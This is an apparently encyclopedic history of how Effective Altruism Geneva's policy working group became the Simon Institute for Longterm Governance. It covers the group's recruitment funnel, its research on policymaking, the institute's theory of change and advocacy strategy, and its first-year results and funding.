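# From Effective Altruism Geneva to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance

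## Effective Altruism Geneva and its policy working group, 2015–2020

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works on how states might jointly govern the most capable AI models. Digital Watch, in *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, describes its current focus as "frontier AI diplomacy", which covers research on international AI governance and courses for diplomats and civil servants. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the institute in March 2021. They had met in 2014 while studying international relations, and in 2015 they founded Effective Altruism Geneva (EA Geneva), a local group of the effective altruism movement. The institute grew out of a small team they ran inside EA Geneva from about 2018, which studied how governments and international organisations make policy.

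Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on what they find, often through donations or their choice of career. Many are longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. Longtermists worry about global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, which could cause very severe harm worldwide. They worry most about existential risks, which could drive humanity extinct or permanently destroy its potential. One country can rarely deal with such risks alone, which makes Geneva a useful place to work on them. The city is a seat of the United Nations, and nearly every government has a diplomatic mission there. Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, called it the key operational and diplomatic hub of international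 policymaking.

Seifert posts as konrad on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The oldest entry on his account is a notice for a meetup at the Ethnobar in April 2015. EA Switzerland, the national body, dates the founding of EA Geneva to 13 October 2015. Seifert gave up his degree in 2016 to professionalise the group, which had full-time staff from July 2017. Stauffer, who stayed closer to research, studied complexity science, worked on forecasting at Geneva's Graduate Institute, and advised the European Commission's research centre on the use of evidence in policy. He also took a job at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, an office at the University of Geneva that connects scientists with the UN.

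EA Geneva later merged with its Zurich counterpart to form EA Switzerland, and the Geneva association became its legal host. EA Switzerland now counts around 200 active members and lists Geneva as one of five local groups (*Effective Altruism Switzerland*). The Geneva group looks much less active than it once was. Its page, *Effective Altruism Geneva*, invites people to a Signal chat for ad hoc events and asks for volunteers to organise more.

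### The engagement funnel

In August 2018, Seifert and his colleague Nora Ammann published *Local Community Building Funnel and Activities*, which set out the staff's fairly elaborate theory of how a stranger becomes a committed effective altruist. "Community building" is the movement's term for finding, teaching and connecting people who may act on its ideas, and a funnel is a marketing model of a process that many people enter and few complete. Seifert and Ammann wanted their funnel to have impact, mainly by steering people into jobs that the movement considered a top priority. They also wanted it to produce a healthy local group, by which they meant one whose members knew each other and helped each other improve.

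They sorted people into three concentric circles: the public, meaning anyone who might be interested; members, who had completed an introductory workshop; and the core, who had completed an advanced one.

A newcomer would typically start at a themed social, an evening somewhere quiet with drinks. It opened with a ten-minute pitch for effective altruism, followed by an hour or two on a topic that a member had prepared, and then at least an hour of conversation. Anyone who wanted more could sign up for the introductory workshop, which meant committing to half an hour of reading. The organisers hoped the reading would correct the idea that effective altruism means helping where you can see the results yourself, and would put off people unwilling to prepare.

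The workshop had six hours of material, taught over three weekly sessions or in one day with lunch. It covered the principles of effective altruism, how to compare causes, consequentialism (the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results), human rationality, the wider movement, and careers and donations. Between ten and sixteen people came each time. Those who completed it became members and gained access to the group's internal chat, coworking space and working groups. Candidates could skip the workshop only if two core members each met them one-to-one and agreed that the candidate already knew the material.

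The organisers held one-to-one meetings throughout the scheme. Each lasted between thirty minutes and an hour and had a stated objective, such as planning a career. Staff logged notes from the meetings so that they could analyse them later. Seifert and Ammann thought these meetings were among the most effective ways to find future core members. The organisers would invite a member to the advanced workshop only after good one-to-ones with at least two core members. The workshop, which the group had not yet run when the post came out, was planned as a day of discussion about coordination and about ethical decision-making, both in ideal conditions and in practice.

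Core members could join a self-improvement group, train as workshop facilitators and attend the discussion dinners. Only they could lead working groups, which explored a topic in depth and wrote reports or project proposals. Each group needed at least two core members as leaders and a detailed project plan with goals and metrics. Ordinary members could suggest or join a group. Leaders sent weekly updates, attended a monthly governance meeting and had to analyse how a well-meant project might do harm. These rules were strict for what was still a club with a few paid staff, but they suited policy work, where newcomers who make mistakes can annoy the people they hope to persuade.

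Seifert and Ammann wrote that most of their early attempts to widen the range of activities looked like a waste of time in hindsight, and that they would have learned faster by running only the central parts of the funnel. Talks to outside bodies such as the local Rotary club led to hardly any collaborations, and one or two new active members was a good result.

### Growth and turnover

An organiser from a smaller group in Madison asked under the post how large EA Geneva was. Seifert answered on 20 August 2018 that it had 83 members and was adding about 20 each quarter. He expected 20–50% of them to become regulars and only 10–30% to get actively involved beyond occasional meetups. The core had 15 people, and he thought it would grow two- to fourfold by the end of the year, to 30–60 people, and more slowly after that. He did not know how many people stayed for longer than a year, which was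 partly why the group had just introduced annual membership renewal.

Seifert next gave a public count in February 2021, in reply to a question asked almost eighteen months earlier. The core then had just over 30 people, the bottom of the range he had forecast for December 2018. He gave no figure for the time in between, so the core may have reached 30 earlier and then stopped growing. The two counts are also not quite comparable. In 2018 the core was meant to consist of people who had completed the advanced workshop, but by 2021 the group had dropped its workshops and Seifert was counting "heavily-involved individuals".

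Turnover explains much of the slow growth. Each year, 10 to 20 of the 30 core members were leaving, which implies that a typical core member stayed for one and a half to three years. Under the 2018 assumptions, the group would recruit 20 new members a quarter, or 80 a year, and 10–30% of them would become active, adding 8 to 24 active people a year. After departures, the core could shrink by as many as 12 people a year or grow by as many as 14, with a gain of one person at the midpoints of these ranges.

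The core did better than that, growing from 15 to just over 30 people in two and a half years, a net gain of about six a year. Seifert estimated that keeping up the growth took 20 to 30 new core members annually, so the staff had to find and train a group at least two thirds the size of the existing core every year.

Seifert seemed fairly relaxed about this. He wrote that the numbers were within his projections. Growth would probably stagnate within two years, he said, but there were now enough committed people to do the outreach and keep others involved without much help from staff. He gave no reason for the departures. The funnel already included how long each person would stay in Geneva, so some people probably left because their degrees or short contracts ended.

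The staff had meanwhile reworked how they recruited and engaged members. At the end of 2019 they scored their existing activities and a list of possible new ones against several criteria, and a fellowship came out near the top. Naomi (2020), who ran it with Seifert, reported on its first half-year. Each fellow set a goal for the next few months, had regular one-to-ones, and met the other fellows every two weeks. By July 2020 the programme had drawn 34 applications. The organisers accepted 22 people, eight of them new to the group, and 17 were still active. Half of the 22 were working on career plans. Asked how much more good they would do because of the fellowship, the fellows gave a median answer of 20%, which mainly reflects their enthusiasm. Two had got halfway through hiring processes at effective altruist organisations, and one then took a job elsewhere. Only one of the 17 active fellows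 worked for a UN agency, which is strikingly few for a group in Geneva. General recruitment was a slow way for the group's founders to reach the UN, if that was their aim.

Naomi later changed the fellowship again because newcomers and experienced members had found it hard to hold deep discussions together. She limited it to advanced members and added a five-week introductory seminar for everyone else.

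### A network of communities

Seifert had doubts about community building well before these figures came in. In *Better models for EA development*, an essay published for EA Geneva in September 2018, he argued that the movement was misusing the word "community". He defined a community as a group of people with a shared identity who care for each other. Caring in this sense takes time, so a person can care for only a limited number of people, even if their moral concern extends to every being on Earth. Seifert thought the limit was around 30 people, roughly the size of a band of hunter-gatherers. By his definition, a movement of thousands spread over several continents cannot be a community and is instead a network, some of whose members belong to communities inside it. He warned that calling the network a community gives people a false sense of belonging that is bound to disappoint them.

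The terminology affected funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and funds many local groups, was then giving out "community building" grants. The only number it used to judge recipients was how many people they had steered into "priority roles". Seifert pointed out that this measures recruitment. He didn't object to recruitment, and EA Geneva had accepted the grant terms because they made sense, but he thought the terms had little to do with community and that specialised professionals would recruit better than local volunteers. CEA continued to fund the group. Its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists two grants to EA Geneva in 2019, one for two full-time posts for twelve months and another for one post for six.

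He proposed replacing the muddle with a division of labour. CEA would become a "network developer" that maintained quality and kept the parts aligned, while other organisations would support local groups or supply services hard to provide from a distance. The small communities would look after their own members and produce specialised teams. He believed the movement's hubs in Oxford and Berkeley had grown this way, around professional organisations started by close friends, couples or colleagues. He therefore thought groups of friends should look for a project to work on together, and volunteer groups should ask what they could do professionally, which he called "the ultimate stress test".

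The argument about the limits of care is plausible. The claim about what makes organisations effective has much less support, since Seifert offered no data and the two hubs are examples he chose himself. Success may lead to close friendships in organisations as often as close friendships lead to success, and he admitted this was a chicken-and-egg problem.

A commenter liked the distinctions but could not tell what Seifert was recommending. The commenter asked whether he wanted more money to go to community building and, if so, what the evidence was. If he was only offering a hypothesis, the commenter wanted to know why it read like advice. The commenter also could not see how the proposed arrangement differed from the existing one, and guessed that Seifert wanted to remove a middle layer.

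Seifert's reply was clearer than the essay. He conceded that the disagreement on the second point was mostly about labels and definitions. On the first, he advised people with a lot of time to give to look for a concrete project without significant downside risks before starting a local group. He suggested career coaching as a good first project, because a coach has to keep learning, gets feedback quickly and can do little damage in a private conversation. A funder could then give small grants to people who did well and renew them according to results. The commenter was satisfied with this answer. The founders were doing something similar themselves, except that they had started the local group first.

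Seifert was still thinking about the idea in September 2021, when he and Ammann published *The role of tribes in achieving lasting impact and how to create them*. It is a long guide to building a "tribe", meaning a small group of friends who share resources and make long-term commitments to one another. They wrote that the EA network "cannot and should not be anybody's main support network", and that a tribe builds trust by working on a concrete project. They thanked "Maxime and Jan Pieter for being part of this journey". These are presumably Stauffer and Jan Pieter Snoeij, who had worked together on policy research at EA Geneva, so the policy team and the circle of friends overlapped heavily. In July 2022 Ammann added that she no longer fully endorsed everything in the post, but the rest of the group, by then five people including Seifert, stood by it.

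### The policy working group

Effective Altruism Geneva's working groups started in earnest in May 2018, and Seifert and Stauffer later said their own policy work began at about the same time. That work covered the very broad subject of "understanding and improving policymaking".

In March 2019, the EA Meta Fund, which pools donations for projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, gave $18,000 to Stauffer and Snoeij. EA Funds explained in *March 2019: EA Meta Fund Grants* (2019) that the two would work full-time, studying which methods of setting priorities suit which circumstances in government and writing a research agenda on improving policymaking "from an altruistic and scientific point of view". One of them would then test hypotheses from the agenda under a contract with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. The fund's managers knew of no thorough, systematic account of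 policymaking and how to improve it, and thought that one could guide research, careers and donations.

They called the grant speculative and justified it largely by what they might learn from it. They said they had considered the risks of each grant but would not discuss them, so their published reasons are all in favour. The grant was 3.5% of what the fund paid out in that round and cannot have supported two full-time researchers in Geneva for long.

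The research seems to have grown into a book. Stauffer said in 2020 that he and Seifert had begun writing one about eighteen months earlier, which was close to the date of the grant. He presented its fourth chapter in *How to guard the guardians themselves*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. He started from the view that policymakers already have more information than they can use. Most efforts to help them consist of supplying more and better evidence, but he wanted to know what helps a small team of officials turn that evidence into a decision.

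He and Seifert interviewed 30 diplomats, technical officers and policymakers, read the literature, and drew up a list of twelve strategies, which they cut to four. They found 194 references on the four and reviewed 111 of them. They rated the evidence for each strategy on its size, quality and consistency, and on how much of it came from political settings. Stauffer reported the following.

| Strategy | What it involves | Quality of studies | Consistency of results | Relevance to politics |
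|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-criteria decision analysis | A formal procedure for scoring options against many criteria | Much lower than for nudging | Much better than for nudging | Good |
| Serious games | In-person simulations in which people experience the results of their decisions | Weak | Acceptable | High |
| Nudging | Small changes to the way a choice is laid out | High | Poor | None; the studies concern passwords, food or energy use |
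| Diversity in teams | Mixing backgrounds, seniority or ethnicity | Low | Very low | Slight; most studies concern companies |

Stauffer and Seifert rated the overall evidence for all four strategies "medium", for different reasons, so the ranking depended on a second score, for expected impact. For this score, they asked whether a strategy contributed to things that help groups decide well, such as cohesion and a clear process, and whether it suited the conditions of politics, such as uncertainty and lack of time. They answered each question yes or no because the literature did not support finer distinctions. Multi-criteria decision analysis (which EA Geneva had used a few months earlier to choose its fellowship) and serious games scored well above nudging and diversity.

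Stauffer said nudging scored low partly because nobody had studied it in political decision-making. That is a reason to be unsure whether nudging works there, but he seems to have counted it as a sign that it does not. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), one of the favoured strategies, is a family of more than 60 methods, and different methods give different answers. The largest gap, which Stauffer acknowledged, was that the review covered the ingredients of good group decisions but could not show that the decisions themselves got better. "We don't know whether MCDA leads to helping more people", he said. He asked for careful experiments and said he would be happy if other researchers did a much better job.

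Stauffer's remarks about the officials he had met and his own plans already show much of the later institute's approach. Many officials told him that everyone knew better decision-making mattered but nobody had time for it. When he pitched training at the UN, people asked what evidence there was that it worked, and they were very interested to hear that multi-criteria decision analysis had been in use for decades. Some diplomats were less receptive, telling him that policymaking was too complex to control and that the thing to do was network. Asked whether to educate the public or decision-makers, Stauffer chose decision-makers, because what little evidence he had found on lobbying and advocacy favoured working from the inside. He and his colleagues were already planning a serious game about biological risks for the World Economic Forum and then the UN.

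In *Call for feedback and input on longterm policy book proposal*, posted in July 2020, Stauffer and Seifert (2020) asked forum readers to criticise their plan for a book titled *Longterm Political Decision-making*. The subtitle described it as a field guide to putting future generations at the centre of policy. Its five chapters would explain why political institutions neglect future generations, how policymaking works, how to influence it, how to improve decisions, and what to research next. They intended the book for both people who work in policy and scholars who study it.

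The people who worked in policy were not persuaded. A user named weeatquince, who promoted long-term policymaking in the UK parliament, expected the book to be of "medium-low value" to policymakers. In weeatquince's view, the chapters on how policy works covered what any practitioner knows, and EA Geneva's earlier research had also been accurate but basic. Comparing the four strategies seemed academic, because they are different kinds of thing and an official would rarely have to choose between them. Khorton, who also worked in policy, would be disappointed to buy a book on longtermist policymaking "and find out that it's just explaining how my job works!" Others thought the chapters belonged in two separate books.

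Later the same day weeatquince softened the verdict, writing that a good summary of the academic work on how policy gets made and how outsiders influence it could be very useful, and that the authors should develop the idea further. Still, the officials they hoped to help already knew what the authors had learned in two years of study, though it was new to most effective altruists.

Stauffer had hoped to finish the manuscript by the end of that summer and publish it by early 2021. By March 2021, when Stauffer and Seifert announced the institute, they had set the book aside and planned to release the material as a series of working papers, which they thought would be more useful and quicker to revise.

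## How the Simon Institute was designed, and why

When Stauffer and Seifert announced the Simon Institute on 29 March 2021, they gave a practical reason for turning the working group into a separate organisation. Their policy work depended on people they knew personally, and to grow beyond that, they said, "we needed to bring all threads together in one organization". They also thought there was demand. They had interviewed more than 50 policymakers and researchers, and most of the policymakers saw a need for support. This is fairly weak evidence. Few officials would turn down help in the abstract, and many had already told Stauffer that nobody had time to work on better decision-making.

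Another reason was that some longtermist officials in the UN, the EU and the US supported the project but could not do so publicly because of their jobs. An outside body could start discussions that would cause an insider political trouble or hold back their career, and could help these officials coordinate at less risk to each.

In April 2022, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reported that funders had found it harder to evaluate than two individuals would have been, and had worried that it would be harder to shut down if it failed. The founders had applied for funding as an organisation anyway because they thought their plans required institutional credibility.

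They brought three years of research and contacts from EA Geneva, along with a working partnership of almost six years. EA Geneva would collect donations until the institute had official nonprofit status. It would also screen requests for career advice and pass suitable people on. Stauffer kept his job at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, and his salary gave Seifert enough security to give up his community-building grant.

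The six members of the governing board came from the founders' network. Ralph Hertwig directed the Max Planck Institute's Centre for Adaptive Rationality, and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos headed research in a department of decision analytics at Southampton. Catherine Rhodes ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, Martina Kunz was a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Igor Linkov worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer worked. Going by these posts, the board had expertise in decision-making and risk but included no diplomat or UN official. The founders looked to a separate group of advisers for knowledge of diplomacy.

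Both founders had funding until the end of 2021, and they asked for between $113,000 and about $2 million more. The lower sum would pay for roughly one full-time post and keep the institute going as it was until the end of 2022. The higher sum would let them plan two years ahead with about seven staff.

### The theory of change

Stauffer and Seifert published a theory of change, the steps by which an organisation expects its work to reach its goal. It starts with the future of civilisation and works down to the training of officials.

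| Link | What the founders claimed | What they offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Civilisation should flourish in the long term | Nothing; this is the value they start from |
| Risk | Humanity must therefore anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks, and build resilient systems | Assertion |
| Policy | Policymaking is the most influential form of "explicit value-driven coordination", so it can be used to reduce the risks | Assertion |
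| Improvements | Public narratives, institutions, policy agendas and decision-making all need to change | References for institutions and agendas; none for narratives or decision-making |
| The institute's part | Work on decision-making builds the capacity to achieve the other three changes | An argument about what close contact with officials makes possible |

Few longtermists would dispute the link between flourishing and catastrophic risk. The claim about policymaking is more doubtful than it looks, because the phrase "explicit value-driven coordination" leaves out markets and new technologies, which also shape the future without anyone first agreeing on values. Policymaking could be the strongest form of deliberate coordination and still affect the future less than what companies and laboratories do.

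The institute's own part matters most. The founders wanted decision-makers to pay more attention to ethics, use more evidence and sound reasoning, understand complex systems and tail risks (rare events with extreme results), cope better with uncertainty and urgency, and deal more productively with disagreement and groupthink. Most of this would help any official with any goal, so a delegation that reasons better may just defend its country's short-term interests better. Only the attention to ethics and to tail risks clearly favours future generations, and the ethics would have to be of the right kind.

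The argument they did give was largely about access. They saw policymaking as a process of argument in which consensus emerges gradually as people interact. An organisation that supports this process gets to know the participants and what they lack, and can later connect them with researchers. This is plausible, and it would hold even if the training did not improve decisions. Stauffer's earlier review had left open whether it would.

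The founders promised a working paper setting out the theory in more detail, and uploaded a draft, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, in late April 2021. In it they introduced the idea of "long-term institutional fit", which has spatial, temporal, functional and representational dimensions, and used it to identify where policymaking institutions need to improve. The idea seems more useful for deciding which institutions to reform than for showing why support for decision-making should come first.

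The theory led to three kinds of work. The institute would train "policy networks", the founders' term for everyone who helps create policy, including civil servants, academics, lobbyists and elected officials. It would also build a community of longtermist civil servants and researchers in Geneva, and do research on policymaking. One of its first projects was a tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness for people involved in the UN's Biological Weapons Convention.

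### Why Simon

The institute is named after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American scholar who worked in political science, psychology, economics and computer science. He is best known for the idea of bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* contrasts this idea with the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences, and can work out which is best. Simon wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have.

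He applied this to organisations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978), described how he replaced the all-knowing entrepreneur with several cooperating decision-makers, whose limited knowledge and personal and social ties constrain them. They cannot find the best option, so each settles for a satisfactory one while taking account of how the others are solving their own problems.

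A UN negotiation fits this description well. The description also explains why the founders did not want to produce more reports. CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and others already supplied information about catastrophic risks, and the Simon Institute was to help officials absorb it. But Simon's picture raises a difficulty for longtermists. In the Academy's summary, firms look for acceptable solutions to acute problems. If governments do the same, even well-trained officials will usually put the day's urgent problems ahead of a catastrophe that may never happen.

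### Where to work, and under what name

The founders chose the international level over the national one partly because reducing catastrophic risks calls for coordination between states. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits later generations and every country, including those that did not contribute, so countries are tempted to leave the work to others. The founders also thought national security concerns held back work inside governments, whereas multilateral bodies offered neutral ground.

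Their other reason was neglect, since longtermist policy organisations worked mainly on national policy in the United States or Britain, with a little activity in the EU. The founders did little to rule out the possibility that these organisations had judged international policy unpromising rather than overlooked it. They argued that international law, norms and standards influence what states do, and that what happens in Geneva "ripples back to national governments", but they did not estimate the size of this effect. A year later the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance described the UN more modestly, as a source of symbolism with some power to set agendas and design policy.

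Several of the arguments for Geneva were practical. The city has 300,000 residents, and more people than that attend policy events there each year. Local foundations held $17 billion, most of it reserved for local use and almost impossible to get from elsewhere. The founders had lived in Geneva since 2014 and had their contacts there. They expected to support similar efforts in Brussels if the institute proved its worth, and about a year later Seifert, writing as konrad, still thought it sensible to expand to the EU if the institute could grow sustainably. They didn't discuss New York, where the UN's General Assembly and Security Council meet. That omission is odd, since they called Geneva "the heart of the UN", and it suggests that they chose Geneva largely because of their existing network.

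The branding was a compromise. Stauffer and Seifert put "longterm governance" in the name to help establish it as a field and to recognise allies more easily. They also hoped an explicit commitment would keep them from drifting into projects far from their values. They judged that diplomats would find the long-term future unusual but not off-putting, since the UN's sustainability agenda and the EU's work on foresight had already made concern for future generations respectable.

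However, the founders dropped the effective altruism label because they feared for the institute's reputation, did not want the work to become politicised, and wanted to avoid interfering with other effective altruist activities. The institute's website was aimed at policymakers, while the forum post was for effective altruists and described what the institute would do for them, including career advice and introductions to officials. The post was public, but an official who saw only the website might not have learned of the founders' background in effective altruism.

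Seifert and Stauffer kept their personal ties to effective altruism. The European Leadership Network's later profile, *Konrad Seifert*, describes Seifert as a board member of EA Switzerland and a volunteer adviser on donations and careers. Manifund, a platform where projects raise money, lists Stauffer as a board member of EA Geneva.

The founders' main precaution against doing harm was to avoid policy recommendations and advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future". They planned to work with small groups through personal contacts, and to attach their training to projects of established bodies such as the Swiss Mission and the UN's training institute. They thought that implementing a proposal takes years of sustained effort, and that a new organisation that attracts a lot of attention can't control what follows.

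### Insiders and outsiders

Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft of the announcement, questioned this caution on the forum the next day. He thought the founders had left out an option between building capacity and campaigning in public. An organisation could quietly make specific recommendations to a few key people, which might work especially well for cheap, technical policies that most of the public ignores. CSER and others seemed to be doing this already. He also raised the possibility that important opportunities would close soon, making a higher risk of backfire worth accepting, though he did not believe this himself. He asked whether anyone had compared historical cases to see which approach worked.

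Seifert largely accepted the first point. He counted quiet advocacy as part of building capacity because it helps an organisation find allies and test ideas on a small scale, so the promise to avoid advocacy was narrower than it first appeared. For the time being, the institute would advocate only general messages, such as that the world neglects catastrophic threats, and recommend better ways of making decisions.

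Seifert argued more firmly against urgency. He said that longtermists did not yet have policies developed enough to lobby into law, and that a new organisation that sounded alarmist would soon lose what little credibility it had. He expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, perhaps beginning with the UN's reassessment of its 2030 agenda. Aird suggested that longtermists as a whole could divide their efforts between near and distant opportunities, with the institute concentrating on the distant ones, and Seifert agreed.

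Seifert assumed that more and more organisations were analysing policy, which left the institute free to do something else. But he also said that none of the resulting proposals were ready. If he was right about both, the institute was building a channel for proposals that others still had to develop, and it did not plan to help write them.

Seifert reported that insider strategies, in which people work directly within policy networks, seemed more promising than public campaigns. Studies, especially from the United States, had found that an advocacy campaign's budget does not correlate with its success, while an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions do. He said a systematic review of how academics engage with policy was consistent with this, but that the comparison deserved more scrutiny. Aird called the evidence a small update in favour of insiders.

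These findings seem to justify a small update. Connected advocates may succeed because of their connections, or because they know enough to choose fights they can win. Large budgets may go to the hardest fights, which would hide any effect of the money. More importantly, money can pay for lobbyists as well as marches, so the finding about budgets is weak evidence about whether public pressure works. The results also come mainly from a national system, and the founders had chosen the UN precisely because it was different. They had favoured insiders for some time. In their 2020 book proposal, Stauffer and Seifert already advised readers to choose an "insider, collaborative and multi-level strategy".

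Aird then offered two counterexamples. He guessed that public advocacy on climate change had created opportunities for action, because politicians now knew that some people would vote on the issue, and he had the impression that marches and protests had done the same for civil rights. He said he had not looked into either closely. Seifert replied that public advocacy "doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". He argued that policymakers under pressure want to be seen to act and do whatever looks best at the time, so pressure helps only when a good proposal is ready.

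If Aird was right about the history, his examples count against the first half of Seifert's phrase. A politician who takes up climate change because voters care about it has changed their agenda, whether or not a good bill exists. Seifert's stronger point is that public pressure can put a subject on the agenda without determining what governments do about it, and longtermists had little to offer governments. The two examples can't show how often pressure succeeds, because people remember the movements that won. Insiders often leave no public trace, whether they succeed or fail.

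An example in Seifert's favour came later in 2021, when the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* used the term "existential risk". According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute had helped to get the term included through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. That is how an insider strategy should work, although getting a term into a report is a long way from changing policy. Ord had also made his case in public, including in a *Guardian* article that Seifert had called an edge case of advocacy.

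Seifert's last argument was that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird pointed out that members of the European Parliament do, and that UN delegates answer to governments that answer to voters. He thought he had heard of public opinion affecting countries' positions on nuclear weapons treaties. His objection seems right, and it is awkward for the founders, whose own case for Geneva relied on the close connection between diplomatic missions and their governments at home.

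### The two-year trial

Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to expand and produce the first signs of impact. The governing board would then decide whether they had succeeded. Within a year and a half, they expected surveys and case studies to show that:

- policymakers used insights and tools from the training in their work;
- policymakers better understood global catastrophic risks and longtermism;
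- longtermists better understood international policymaking;
- individuals improved their career plans;
- the institute's research could pass academic peer review.

Aaron Gertler called the post a model for founders of new organisations and liked the short timeline, but he found some of the measures fuzzy and asked what would happen if the institute failed. Seifert agreed that these measures were fuzzy. The founders still had to establish baselines, which they planned to do through pilot projects by the end of September 2021, leaving a year to collect data. Seifert said the board had full power to decide whether the institute would continue.

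That was an unusually strong commitment for a new charity, but the test was easy to pass. The founders set no thresholds, so a few satisfied trainees and one accepted paper could count as success on several of the measures. None of the five signs required a better policy decision, let alone a lower risk of catastrophe. This was probably unavoidable for an institute that expected most of its impact in 5 to 20 years. The judges were not entirely independent, since the founders had drawn them from their own network and one judge ran the organisation that employed Stauffer. Hertwig, at least, seems to have taken the job seriously. Seifert quoted him as saying that the board had to find out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases", and added that they were not yet sure themselves.

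## The institute's first two years: results, money and criticism

Halfway through the trial period, in April 2022, the Simon Institute published a review of its first year. It had received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000). Only Seifert worked for it full-time. Stauffer gave it at most 60% of a working week on top of his university job, and one contractor had started in March. The institute had run 18 events, published 14 texts, built a database of 270 key contacts and accepted 66 people into a network on long-term governance. It counted 504 attendees at its sessions.

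That is a lot of activity for fewer than two full-time staff. But these figures don't measure whether anyone understood more or made better decisions, and they look less impressive next to the full list of outputs. The list includes ten talks, which probably make up more than half of the 18 events. Almost all the talks were for universities, effective altruists or researchers on existential risk. Six of the texts were blog posts, including one announcing the launch. Eighty of the attendees came to a single event on information overload, which they rated good or excellent.

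### The five signs after a year

The founders offered case studies and testimonials as evidence for the five signs of impact they had chosen at the launch, but no baselines and no survey of what officials had learned. They planned a more systematic assessment for the third quarter of 2022.

| Sign the founders hoped for | What the institute reported | How far this goes |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers use the training in their work | A new tabletop exercise on pandemics, and two invitations to run it | No example of an official using it |
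| Policymakers better understand catastrophic risks and longtermism | After a workshop, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council wanted to understand these risks better | Interest in learning, which comes before any learning |
| Longtermists better understand international policymaking | Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford valued its help in dealing with the UN | Testimony from partners, some of them named |
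| Individuals improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls and three examples of people's decisions | Some influence, with the value still unknown |
| Research can pass peer review | One paper accepted and two rejected | Achieved, narrowly |

The evidence is best for the researchers. Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER asked the institute to help design a two-day online workshop for about 30 people, half of them existential risk researchers and half risk managers from international organisations. She reported that the institute's ideas and facilitation were instrumental. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, said she would help clarify the concept of existential risk for use in policy.

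Many officials understood probabilities even less well than the founders had thought, and asked why they should focus on unlikely events when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous.

The institute's examples of its career advice are hard to judge. One person stayed at a major French think tank, another chose a master's in public policy over going into politics, and a consultant made their research more relevant to policy. The institute claimed only that people found the advice helpful, and it expected most of the value to show after a few years.

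The institute's clearest results came from peer review. The journal *Complexity* accepted, after major revisions, a paper that models policymaking as a set of networks that change together. *Futures* rejected *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, which set out the theory of change, and *Government Information Quarterly* rejected the review of four decision-making strategies that Stauffer had presented in 2020. Journals often reject good papers, and the institute was already reworking *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*. But the founders had based much of their case for the institute on the two rejected papers, and they said the accepted one was not meant to be directly useful to policymakers.

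### Training without trainees

Training was supposed to be the institute's main work, but it produced the fewest results, in large part because of the pandemic. Key UN events in March and July 2021 moved online, with time slots too short for the intensive sessions the founders had designed. A two-hour workshop on behavioural science and existential risk became a talk, and a two-day course on the UN for researchers in Oxford was cut to two hours online. The institute held only one public event in person, a poorly attended talk by a CSER researcher alongside a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention.

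The tabletop exercise had problems that would outlast COVID-19. It took three hours, a long time for a busy diplomat, and many diplomats would have needed security clearance to take part, though the institute did not explain why. The institute concluded that it should take the exercise to places diplomats already used, starting with national missions and existing training programmes in Geneva.

The founders also had trouble finding the right words. Different UN bodies talk in terms of security, development, sustainability or human rights, so the institute had to present its subject differently to each. Officials who wanted to focus on progress found talk of existential risk off-putting. Others thought the proposed solutions relied on a techno-utopian outlook that clashed with their idea of living within the planet's limits. Some of the institute's language was too theoretical for officials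 and not technical enough for researchers. The founders worried that changing the framing for each audience might cause confusion, and planned studies to test which messages worked. COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine did give them examples that everyone recognised.

### The dinner in November 2021

The institute's other major in-person event went much better. The biosecurity group at the Future of Humanity Institute was coming to Geneva for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states, and asked the Simon Institute for help. The founders gave the researchers practical information and arranged lunches and dinners. At one of the dinners, the researchers met senior figures from important national delegations and international organisations, who could speak more openly than at the official meeting.

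The dinner cost the institute between $6,000 and $7,000, including staff time. A grantmaker who funded longtermist work on biosecurity said they would have paid about $50,000 for it, which suggests they thought the contacts were valuable. That sum is more than EA Funds gave the institute in its entire first year.

However, the grantmaker named a hypothetical price after the event and did not have to pay it. The institute did not identify this person or say whether they had attended. The price is also a guess at what the contacts might lead to, so it isn't evidence that they led to anything. The institute said that the contacts had already been useful to other projects, but not which projects or how. The ratio also doesn't apply to the rest of the year's work, since the founders naturally chose one of their best events as their example. The dinner shows that they could bring the right people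 together, which was an achievement for an organisation less than a year old, but nobody could yet say whether it had made a biological catastrophe less likely.

### Why funders hesitated

The institute sought funding mainly from EA Funds. Six proposals for a total of about $600,000 brought in $46,000, or 8%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, turned down an application for network-building without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found the institute promising but thought its record was too short to recommend it.

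According to the institute, funders worried mostly about downside risk. The founders had ambitious plans that would put them in the public eye, and little record of managing such risks when engaging with policymakers.

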